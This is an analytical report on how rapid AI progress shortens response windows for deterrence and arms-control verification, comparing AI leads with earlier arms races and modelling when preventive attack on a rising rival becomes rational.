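# Response Time and Rapid AI Progress: Deterrence, Arms Control Verification and Government Decisions

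## What a response window is and why deterrence depends on it

A response window is the time between the start of a rival's dangerous move and the last moment at which a response can still stop or offset it. The move might be a missile launch, a secret weapons programme, or a hidden effort to build artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond what other states have. A state has some hope of deterring such a move if it can notice it and respond within the window. Otherwise, it must rely on its rival's goodwill or act first.

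Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the late 1950s, when hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles led American strategists to ask whether their country could still hit back after a Soviet surprise attack. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) attributed much of the danger to the weapons themselves. He wrote that they gave an advantage to the side that started a war and had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions". They also made it harder for each side to predict what the other had or would soon have. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, raises the same worries about time and prediction because its capabilities can change within months.

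### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act by making a rival expect to lose more from it than it would gain. A state can threaten harm in return, which strategists call deterrence by punishment, or take away the gain, which they call deterrence by denial. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes the political scientist Michael Mazarr, who describes denial as making an act "infeasible or unlikely to succeed". The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography, dates the first definition of the pair to 1960. Either kind of threat works only if the rival believes it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling says the hardest part is communicating one's own intentions, since governments sometimes bluff and sometimes make sincere threats but then change their minds.

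Deterrence by denial requires a defence already in place or a response that arrives before the adversary's move succeeds. Deterrence by punishment can work with a later response, provided the ability to punish survives. In nuclear strategy, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability.

Many writers of the 1950s took this ability for granted. One commentator argued that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) replied that even if the ten bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack would be about one in a million. He then listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive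 the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can study all six and pick the weakest. The third hurdle makes deterrence depend partly on how fast a government can decide, since bombers that survive an attack can't retaliate without orders.

A state with a secure second-strike capability does not have to respond within minutes, because it can retaliate next week as well as it can today. The response window therefore matters most when a response must stop a rival's move from succeeding, or when the move's success would destroy the state's ability to retaliate. A state that fears a rival's decisive AI lead is in this position if the lead would let the rival block every later response.

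### Stability, pre-emption and prevention

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) explained it with the example of two men armed with revolvers in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, but the weapons did not ensure that both would die. Being equally armed did not make them safe, because whoever shot first had the advantage. If each man had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have had much reason to hurry.

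He also gave the idea a simple mathematical form. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, suffering one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. If one side believes the other will attack with probability *P*, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better only while *P* is below 1 − *h*. When *h* is 0.5, waiting is better as long as *P* is below 50%. When *h* is 0.9, attacking becomes the better choice once *P* exceeds 10%, even though both governments still prefer peace to any war.

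Arms-race stability exists when neither side has reason to build up its forces for fear that the other would otherwise gain an edge. It usually breaks down over years, whereas a crisis can turn unstable in minutes.

The same difference in pace separates pre-emptive attacks, which answer a threat that looks imminent, from preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War of Fog* cites Israel's 1967 strike on Arab forces drawn up for battle as an example of pre-emption, and Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as an example of prevention. It adds that officials under President George W. Bush saw little practical difference between the two. Short response windows strengthen the officials' point, because the less time a threat needs to mature, the harder it is to say when it became imminent, though this does not settle the legal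 question.

### Arms control, verification and breakout

Rivals can also try to lengthen the window together. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), treated arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists the three purposes they gave it: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of war if it comes. Having fewer weapons may or may not serve these purposes. Later scholars agree less about what arms control is for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three rival aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, each based on a different theory of why wars start. It finds that the successful agreements served several of these aims at once.

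Mutual restraint doesn't require trust. Schelling's essay gives the example of the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a signed agreement. Each side held back because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. That expectation was the main sanction, and he thought the same would be true under a formal treaty. But the threat to resume works only if each side can find out what the other is doing and can resume soon enough to matter.

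Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Schelling set two standards for it. An inspection system should uncover the truth when a party hides it, and it should help an honest party prove its innocence when a rival suspects a violation. A system that does well on one standard can do badly on the other.

Verification mainly guards against breakout, a secret or open dash past an agreed limit to gain an advantage before others can respond. How long a breakout takes depends partly on the limit, and Schelling's arithmetic shows, counterintuitively, that a higher limit can make it take longer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs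 more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. The required ratio of attacking missiles to targets rises from about one to one, to two to one, to three to one. Under a high limit, a cheating country must build many more missiles before it gains an advantage, which gives inspectors more time.

When weapons are limited to low numbers, a small secret gain may be decisive. Schelling thought this was most dangerous when science advances quickly but unevenly between countries. He believed Americans reacted calmly to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, because existing weapons gave them enough security that a shift of a year or two in either side's schedule could not upset the balance. Nuclear forces may give a country that falls behind in AI a similar margin of safety, as long as those forces stay secure.

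### The timing test

For a given move, the test of whether an answer can come in time is an inequality:

**detection delay + assessment + decision + implementation delay < time the rival's move needs to succeed**

Detection delay is the time from the start of a hidden move to the finding that it is happening. Assessment means checking that finding and judging what it means. Decision means choosing a response, including any bargaining with allies or a legislature. Implementation delay is the time from that choice until the response takes effect.

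If a rival starts a secret AI programme, a government might take 3 months to make its first finding, 2 more to reach a confirmed judgement, 2 to decide on a response and 3 to put that response into effect. It would then decide at month 7, and its response would take effect at month 10. If the rival needs 12 months for a breakout, the response takes effect with 2 months to spare. If the rival needs only 8, the breakout succeeds 1 month after the decision and 2 months before the response takes effect, even though the government has acted exactly as it did in the first case.

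Some writers define the window more narrowly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a formal model of a pause in AI development, the economist Li Gan (2026) subtracts the implementation delay first, so the window covers only the time left to find the breach and choose a response. In the 12-month example, that leaves 9 months for 7 months of work, so the margin is still 2 months.

Deterrence depends on the response window because detection is partly a matter of chance. Everything after detection takes 7 months in the example, so inspectors have about five months to find a 12-month breakout and about one month to find an 8-month one. If, purely for illustration, they have a one-in-five chance of success each month, they have about a 67% chance of finding the slower breakout in time and a 20% chance of finding the faster one. A rival deciding whether to attempt a breakout compares the gain from success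 with the loss it would suffer if the response arrived in time. The slower breakout is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about twice the loss, while the faster one is worthwhile if the gain is more than a quarter of the loss. Shortening the breakout by four months therefore weakens deterrence even though the penalty is the same.

The inequality still understates what is required in some respects. A government must be able to sustain its response as well as make it in time. Schelling stressed that the value of warning depends on what a government can do with it, and he asked why a force that could make itself safer on warning had not already done so. Often the reason is that the force cannot maintain the safer posture for long. Bombers can stay in the air for a while, but an opponent can wait until the fuel runs out and the crews tire.

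A government cannot simply cut assessment to respond within the window, because if it saves a month by checking less, it will sometimes respond to a breakout that never happened. In Schelling's model of a warning system, for a given budget, any change in the rules that makes a missed attack less likely makes a false alarm more likely. More spending or better technology can reduce both errors, so the case for investing in detection is stronger than the case for demanding quicker decisions.

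### Three time scales

Debates about AI and "shrinking decision time" often run together problems that unfold at very different speeds.

Leaders facing an incoming nuclear attack have only minutes to respond. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, described the dilemma of a force that can launch within a quarter of an hour. Leaders who launch on a warning may start a war over a false alarm, but if they wait and the warning is real, they may have nothing left to launch. His preferred remedy was to reduce the need for speed by relying on weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines or in hardened silos. These let leaders wait for better evidence, and an opponent who knows they can wait also has less reason to panic.

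Defenders have days to months to respond to a newly found weakness in software or cryptography. The attacker has to turn the flaw into a working attack, while the defenders have to find the affected systems, write a repair and install it, often across thousands of organisations. Repair is a form of denial, and it limits damage even if it deters no one. The Stimson Center (2025) judges better cyber defence less effective as deterrence by denial than policymakers often assume, and argues for clear red lines backed by punishment. Punishment also takes time, because a government must first establish who carried out the attack.

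A rival's gain in AI capability usually takes months to years. The relevant measures are the capability lead, which is how far ahead one side is, and the catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. These can differ widely. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because much of the follower's earlier progress came from the leader's advances. Treating the lead as the response window would halve the estimate of the time available.

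Remedies that suit one timescale do not work well on another. A radar that gives four more minutes of warning does not help when inspection and decision take ten months. A government with months to examine a suspicious data centre gains little from copying the habits of a missile-warning crew.

### What faster AI changes

Faster AI progress can lengthen the left side of the test by slowing detection and assessment. A new technique may hide what inspectors previously knew how to find, as happened during the nuclear test-ban talks. Schelling recalled that between two conferences, somebody worked out facts or ideas that made a ban look harder to police, including "decoupling", a way of muffling an underground explosion. He expected such surprises in every negotiation. A similar surprise in AI would be a training method that needs so much less compute (the chips, data centres and electricity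 behind AI models) that a programme could fit in a building nobody is watching. Assessment may also take longer when analysts have to work out the uses of a capability no one has seen before.

AI can also shorten the time a state needs to respond. It can sort through satellite images and inspection records, help engineers repair software, and speed up a state's own research once the state decides to resume it. These gains are likely to be largest in detection and assessment, which are mostly analysis, and smaller where a response requires a vote, an agreement among allies or a new building.

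On the right side, AI that helps with AI research can shorten a breakout. Growth in compute has a similar effect, even when both sides have stopped advancing their models. In Gan's model, a secret programme that starts later in a pause has more computing power and so needs less time to reach the frozen frontier.

Whether a state can still respond in time depends on how evenly AI speeds up the breakout and each stage of the response. If AI halves every number in the 12-month example, the response takes 5 months and the breakout takes 6, so the state has one month to spare instead of two. If AI halves the breakout time but halves only the detection and assessment delays in the response, the response takes 7.5 months and arrives six weeks too late.

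## How the pace of AI compares with earlier arms races

In earlier arms races, the country that got a new weapon first usually stayed ahead for years, but the United States leads China in AI by months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, described the US lead in May 2026 as "at least several months". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in January 2026 that China's best models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

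| Technology | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain: HMS *Dreadnought* in service, December 1906 | Germany: SMS *Nassau* in service, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States: first test, July 1945 | Soviet Union: first test, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States: first test, November 1952 | Soviet Union: first test, November 1955 | 3 years |
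| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union: first long-range flight, August 1957 | United States: first full-range flight, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States: in service, June 1970 | Soviet Union: in service, 1975 | about 5 years |
| Frontier AI models | United States, since 2023 | China | about 7 months on average |

The AI figure differs in kind from the others because it averages many small races, while each of the other rows records a single race to one weapon. By the time China matched an American model, American companies had usually moved on to a better one.

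### Ships, bombs and missiles

HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns and ran on steam turbines, and she made every older battleship, including Britain's own, much less valuable. Britain built her in about 14 months. Germany knew roughly what it had to match once she was afloat in February 1906, but it laid down *Nassau* only in July 1907 and needed another 26 months to finish her. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for bigger ships, which took until 1914. Almost all of Britain's lead was therefore implementation delay, the time Germany needed to fund, redesign and build its ships.

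The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much time a stolen design can save. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium, and its first production reactor started up only in June 1948, 14 months before the bomb was tested in August 1949. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without espionage the test would have come in 1951 or 1952, which would mean the theft cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. In July 1949, weeks before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

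A government could have put the American lead in hydrogen bombs at nine months or three years, depending on whether it counted any fusion weapon or only the two-stage design used in later weapons. The device that the United States exploded in November 1952 had two stages, but it weighed dozens of tons and no aircraft could have dropped it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry and that drew part of its energy from fusion, but it had a simpler design and a much smaller yield. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955.

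The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental missile. Its R-7 flew in August 1957, and the American Atlas did not cover its full range until November 1958. But the R-7 was huge and slow to fuel, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of launch sites for it. The first Atlas missiles went on alert in late 1959, at about the same time as the first R-7s. The Soviet Union's 15-month lead in testing had not produced a lead in usable weapons. Many Americans still believed in a "missile gap" until satellite photographs showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

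The multiple-warhead missile is the clearest case of a technology advancing faster than arms control talks. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union opened in November 1969, and the first American MIRVed missiles entered service seven months later. Deployment came 22 months after the first flight test, while the talks took 30 months to produce an agreement.

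In the spring of 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspectors on Soviet soil. This would have kept the Soviet Union from developing a technology it had not yet tested. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have been hard to check without inspectors. The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. A test ban might have worked earlier, because each side could watch the other's missile flights from a distance. Once the tests had succeeded, neither side could tell by satellite whether a missile carried one warhead or three. The American lead then lasted about five years, until the Soviet Union put MIRVs on heavier missiles that could each carry more warheads.

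### How fast AI capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, reports that this "time horizon" for software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. In January, Cotra had predicted that the time horizon would most likely be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

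Her upper figure turned out to be about right. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR has few very long tasks to test with and often has to guess how long a person would need for them, so its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically off.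 The reanalysis could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also warns that measurement has become more difficult.

Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, so they leave out other kinds of work. METR's update included some tasks without such answers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated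 horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A time horizon of a week therefore does not mean that a government or an army can hand a week of ordinary work to AI.

The speed of AI research is the measure most directly relevant to response windows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that outsiders do not normally see. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training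 compute did not explain it.

If the doubling is real and lasts, a three-month government review now spans as much progress at Anthropic as a six-month review did before.

But "twice" is the middle of a wide range, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, and METR says that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible reading. So the public has to trust METR on the strongest part of the case. METR had little reason to exaggerate, and the acceleration at one leading company may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker for the field as a whole.

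In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, asks how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Her reasoning goes in steps. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate and total progress doubles, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. The exact figure depends on how much they contributed before:

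**required speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth from compute ÷ growth from methods)**

If methods supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine. She then raises the estimate to roughly ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

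Her result depends on a simple model, and she calls it very uncertain. But the model does explain how large gains in research labour can produce a much smaller gain in capability, because experiments still need chips. Tom Davidson (2026) similarly argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling is enough to refute the strongest claims that computing power would hold research back, but that it could still do so later. How much faster a secret programme could run next year may depend on whether computing power is limiting research by then.

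The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could have seen a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself in a loop). A foreign government that follows public releases would notice such a change late and would have to include that lag in its detection delay.

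*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a narrower skill, the choice of experiments. It gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by a group of 24 human experts. A model that matched that attempt's score with half the computing time got a "compute multiplier" of 2.

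Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The three-month estimate is based on less than a year of releases and has an interval of 1.7 to 5 months.

The same experiment shows much slower progress when models are judged by the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time. By that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. If a follower stays six months behind on both trends, the leader chooses experiments four times as efficiently but gets final results only about a third better. Which advantage matters depends on what the leader wants the AI for. A country short of chips benefits greatly from efficient research, but the quality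 of the results is more important to a rival worried about a sudden breakthrough.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature, though they found none in the human experts' submissions either. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, the two models they tested lost roughly half of their efficiency or more. The older and newer models lost similar shares, so the test gives no sign that progress is slower when the goal is vague.

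Other evidence gives less support for a general acceleration. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that the early answer from another test, InnovationEval, is "no". AI is speeding up the parts of research that have clear goals, but nobody has yet shown that it can do all of the research.

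The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a lead of a given length produces. When the time horizon doubled about every seven months, a country six months ahead had models that could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead makes that ratio about 3.2. At that rate, a lead as long as Britain's in battleships would span more than nine doublings, a factor of nearly 700, if the trend held that long. A lead in AI can therefore become more frightening to the country behind even if it stays the same in months.

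### The gap between the United States and China

The estimates of a lag of several months compare released models on public tests. They do not cover unreleased models, which can make the real gap wider or narrower. American companies have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models private.

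Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how soon a capability reaches everyone else. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they lagged the best models by about three months on average. That is shorter than the lag for Chinese models, partly because it also covers American open models. Both estimates predate the acceleration of 2026. Neither shows whether China could build the same model from scratch, or how many copies it could run.

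The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimated that if the United States tightened its export rules, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

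These figures measure different things. The Horinger comparison covers one site on each side, so it is a better guide to the largest single training run than to a country's total computing power. The Huawei figure covers new chips from one manufacturer and leaves out those that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls. Its paper presents the compute gap as an advantage that Washington could still throw away.

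Even so, a follower with perhaps a tenth of the leader's computing power has stayed within about a year of the leader. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese talent, loopholes in the export rules and copying. Better research methods help too, since a laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs fewer chips to learn the same thing. The *TasteVal* figures don't measure how much this helps large laboratories, because each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, while large laboratories run many at once. A bigger cluster also does not replace the extra rounds of learning that a longer run allows.

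### Why AI is easier to copy than a battleship

Germany had a good idea of what *Dreadnought* could do but still needed nearly three years to build a comparable battleship. The design was a small part of a battleship's cost, and a country with the drawings also needed guns, armour plate, dockyards and thousands of workers. The atomic bomb was easier to copy using secret information, but how quickly a country could build a bomb depended on its plutonium production.

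A trained AI model is a file. Training it may take a huge data centre and months of work, but a copy takes hours to transfer and runs on chips that a rival may already own. Stealing the file therefore gives the rival the finished weapon as well as the design. Without stealing anything, a company can send a rival's model large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. Knowledge also spreads through published methods and departing employees.

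Copying has limits that affect the response window. A follower can distil only a model it can access. Suppose a leader keeps each new model private for six months and a rival needs three more to copy it. The rival then stays about nine months behind however good its copies are, and the leader can widen the gap by waiting longer before each release. The follower also needs chips to run what it copies. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power might match the best model but still run far fewer instances of it, which matters if it wants thousands of them to search for software flaws or do research. A follower that relies on copying also slows down when the leader stops, as in Gan's scenario.

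Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from this policy, but the mechanism is plausible, since blocking copying should lengthen the gap if copying is what keeps it short. The effect on stability is less clear, because a longer lead gives the leading country more time to be careful but also gives its rival more reason to feel threatened.

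### Training, adapting and absorbing

After a new model finishes training, it takes time to change the military balance. Companies train new models, engineers adapt systems already in use, and armed forces learn to fight with the result, each at a different speed.

Leading companies now release improved models every few months. Adapting a system can be much faster, because it may take only new software or fine-tuning, a short period of extra training for a particular job. AI speeds up this work as well. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5, to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on a single task. In a larger, civilian example, Anthropic reports that the makers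 of the Firefox browser, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

The war in Ukraine has shown how fast armies can adapt. When Ukraine first used the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, it hit its target about 70% of the time. After Russia had spent six weeks adjusting its jamming, the figure was 6%. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave these figures in written testimony to the US Congress in March 2024, and said that a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerged. Drones have gone through the same cycle. Both armies jammed the radio links that steer them, and in 2024 Russian units began to use drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Within about a year Ukrainian units were flying their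 own fibre-optic drones in large numbers.

Patt's figures come from one witness and describe a few weapons in one war, so they can't serve as a general rate. They do show that Russia could adapt quickly because it already had the jammers, trained crews and daily evidence of what worked, and only had to change how it used them. Building a new organisation took much longer. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion began, even though it was under far more pressure than any army in peacetime.

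Peacetime armed forces move more slowly, and rushing them can be dangerous. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Osprey did not enter regular service until 2007, 18 years after its first flight.

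Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability in targeting, drone swarms or the search for software flaws "in weeks, not years". This is believable for software flaws, because a small team can use a new model on the day it gets it. It is less believable for targeting and drone swarms. A new model can improve drones that an army already has, as new jamming settings improved Russia's defences, but the army still needs to make the drones, train the crews and work out when commanders should trust the model.

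In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will generally be slow, because their pace will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's failed evaluation designs fit this view. The *TasteVal* result with hidden scoring rules fits it less well, because the newer model did not lose a larger share of its efficiency than the older one.

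If they are right, response windows for most military uses of AI are longer than the pace of new models suggests, because a rival must absorb a capability before it can gain from it. But the organisations that adapt fastest may matter most. An AI company can use its own model to build the next one without retraining an army, and a small hacking unit can start using a new tool at once. The defenders may be thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies, each with its own rules for installing software fixes. Slow institutions then give the attacker an advantage, because they delay only the defence.

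### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre says that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two rivals are in an arms race when each increases its military spending abnormally fast because of the other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year normal and growth above 10% a sign of a race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US Defense Department spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that amount would have raised the total budget by less than 1%. To raise the total by 10%, AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a single year.

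His figures are six years old and leave out private companies, which he says account for most AI spending. He argues that counting them would further weaken the case that there is an arms race, because most of their money does not go into weapons. But a commercial model can find flaws in a rival's military software without appearing in any defence budget, so the spending test is less informative for AI than it was for battleships.

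Scharre sees dangers in the competition, which he prefers to call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. His main worry is an "arms race in speed", where each side automates more of its forces to keep up with the other until people can no longer control the fighting. He also fears that governments which believe they are in a race will field systems before testing them. Both dangers can arise without large military budgets.

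A test based on spending, such as Wallace's, can miss what matters for response time. American military spending, adjusted for inflation, fell in the first half of the 1970s as the United States withdrew from Vietnam, so by Wallace's measure the country was not racing. In the same years, it roughly doubled the number of warheads on its long-range nuclear forces, largely by using MIRVs to put more warheads on each missile.

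## Preventive attack when a rival may soon pull ahead

A state that expects a rival to overtake it can accept the change, bargain over its terms, or attack while it is still stronger. Bargaining should leave both sides better off than war, because war destroys things they could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains one way bargaining can fail, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets out the general condition. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot credibly promise to honour them once it has grown stronger, because nobody can force it to. The declining state therefore has to judge any deal by what its rival will be able to demand later. War can break out even when both governments agree about who would win and how much damage it would do.

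### When attacking now pays

Suppose two states dispute something, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in total over all future years, and a share *s* of that value comes from the next year. If the declining state attacks now, it has a chance *p* of winning everything and loses *c* from fighting, so war is worth *p* − *c*. If it waits a year, its chance of winning drops to *q*.

During the year of waiting, the rising state can concede at most everything the year has to offer, which is *s*. After that it could fight with a 1 − *q* chance of winning, at a cost *k*, so it will not accept less than 1 − *q* − *k* of what remains. The declining state can keep at most *q* + *k*. Attack is the better choice, even against the most generous peace the rival could offer, if

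**p − c > s + (1 − s)(q + k)**

If almost all the value lies in later years, *s* is close to zero and the condition becomes *p* − *q* > *c* + *k*. The state then gains by attacking when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is 60% today but will eventually fall to 20%. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, and each year accounts for 5% of the prize's value. The table compares a shift within one year with the same shift spread evenly over twenty years.

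| | Shift in one year | Shift over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning next year | 20% | 58% |
| Value of attacking now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of waiting, on the best possible terms | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Value of waiting, if the rising state dictates terms from next year | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The last row follows Fearon's original version, in which the rising state offers only just enough to avoid a war. Under either assumption, attack is rational with the fast shift but not with the slow one, although the margin in the slow case is thin when the rising state dictates terms. A state in slow decline will be almost as strong next year as it is now, so it can always postpone the decision and have another year of peace.

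Leaders rarely know that a shift is coming. If power stays as it is, the best possible peace in this example is worth about 0.72, so attacking is the better choice only if they put the chance of the fast shift above roughly 57%. A change in this estimate can therefore change their decision even if the technology stays the same.

Nuclear weapons, however, discourage preventive attack. If a war would do the attacker more damage than everything in dispute is worth, attacking brings a net loss and no shift in power can justify it. This deterrent can fail in two ways. Leaders may believe that the rival's lead threatens their country's survival, in which case they expect a net loss from peace too. Or they may find a form of attack that would do their country far less damage than a war, such as covert sabotage.

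A less risky attack usually achieves less, though. Sabotage that set the leading American AI programme back six months would nearly eliminate its average lead over China. But the programme would resume, and the attacker would soon have to decide again whether to attack a rival that was angrier and better defended.

### How likely an attack over AI is

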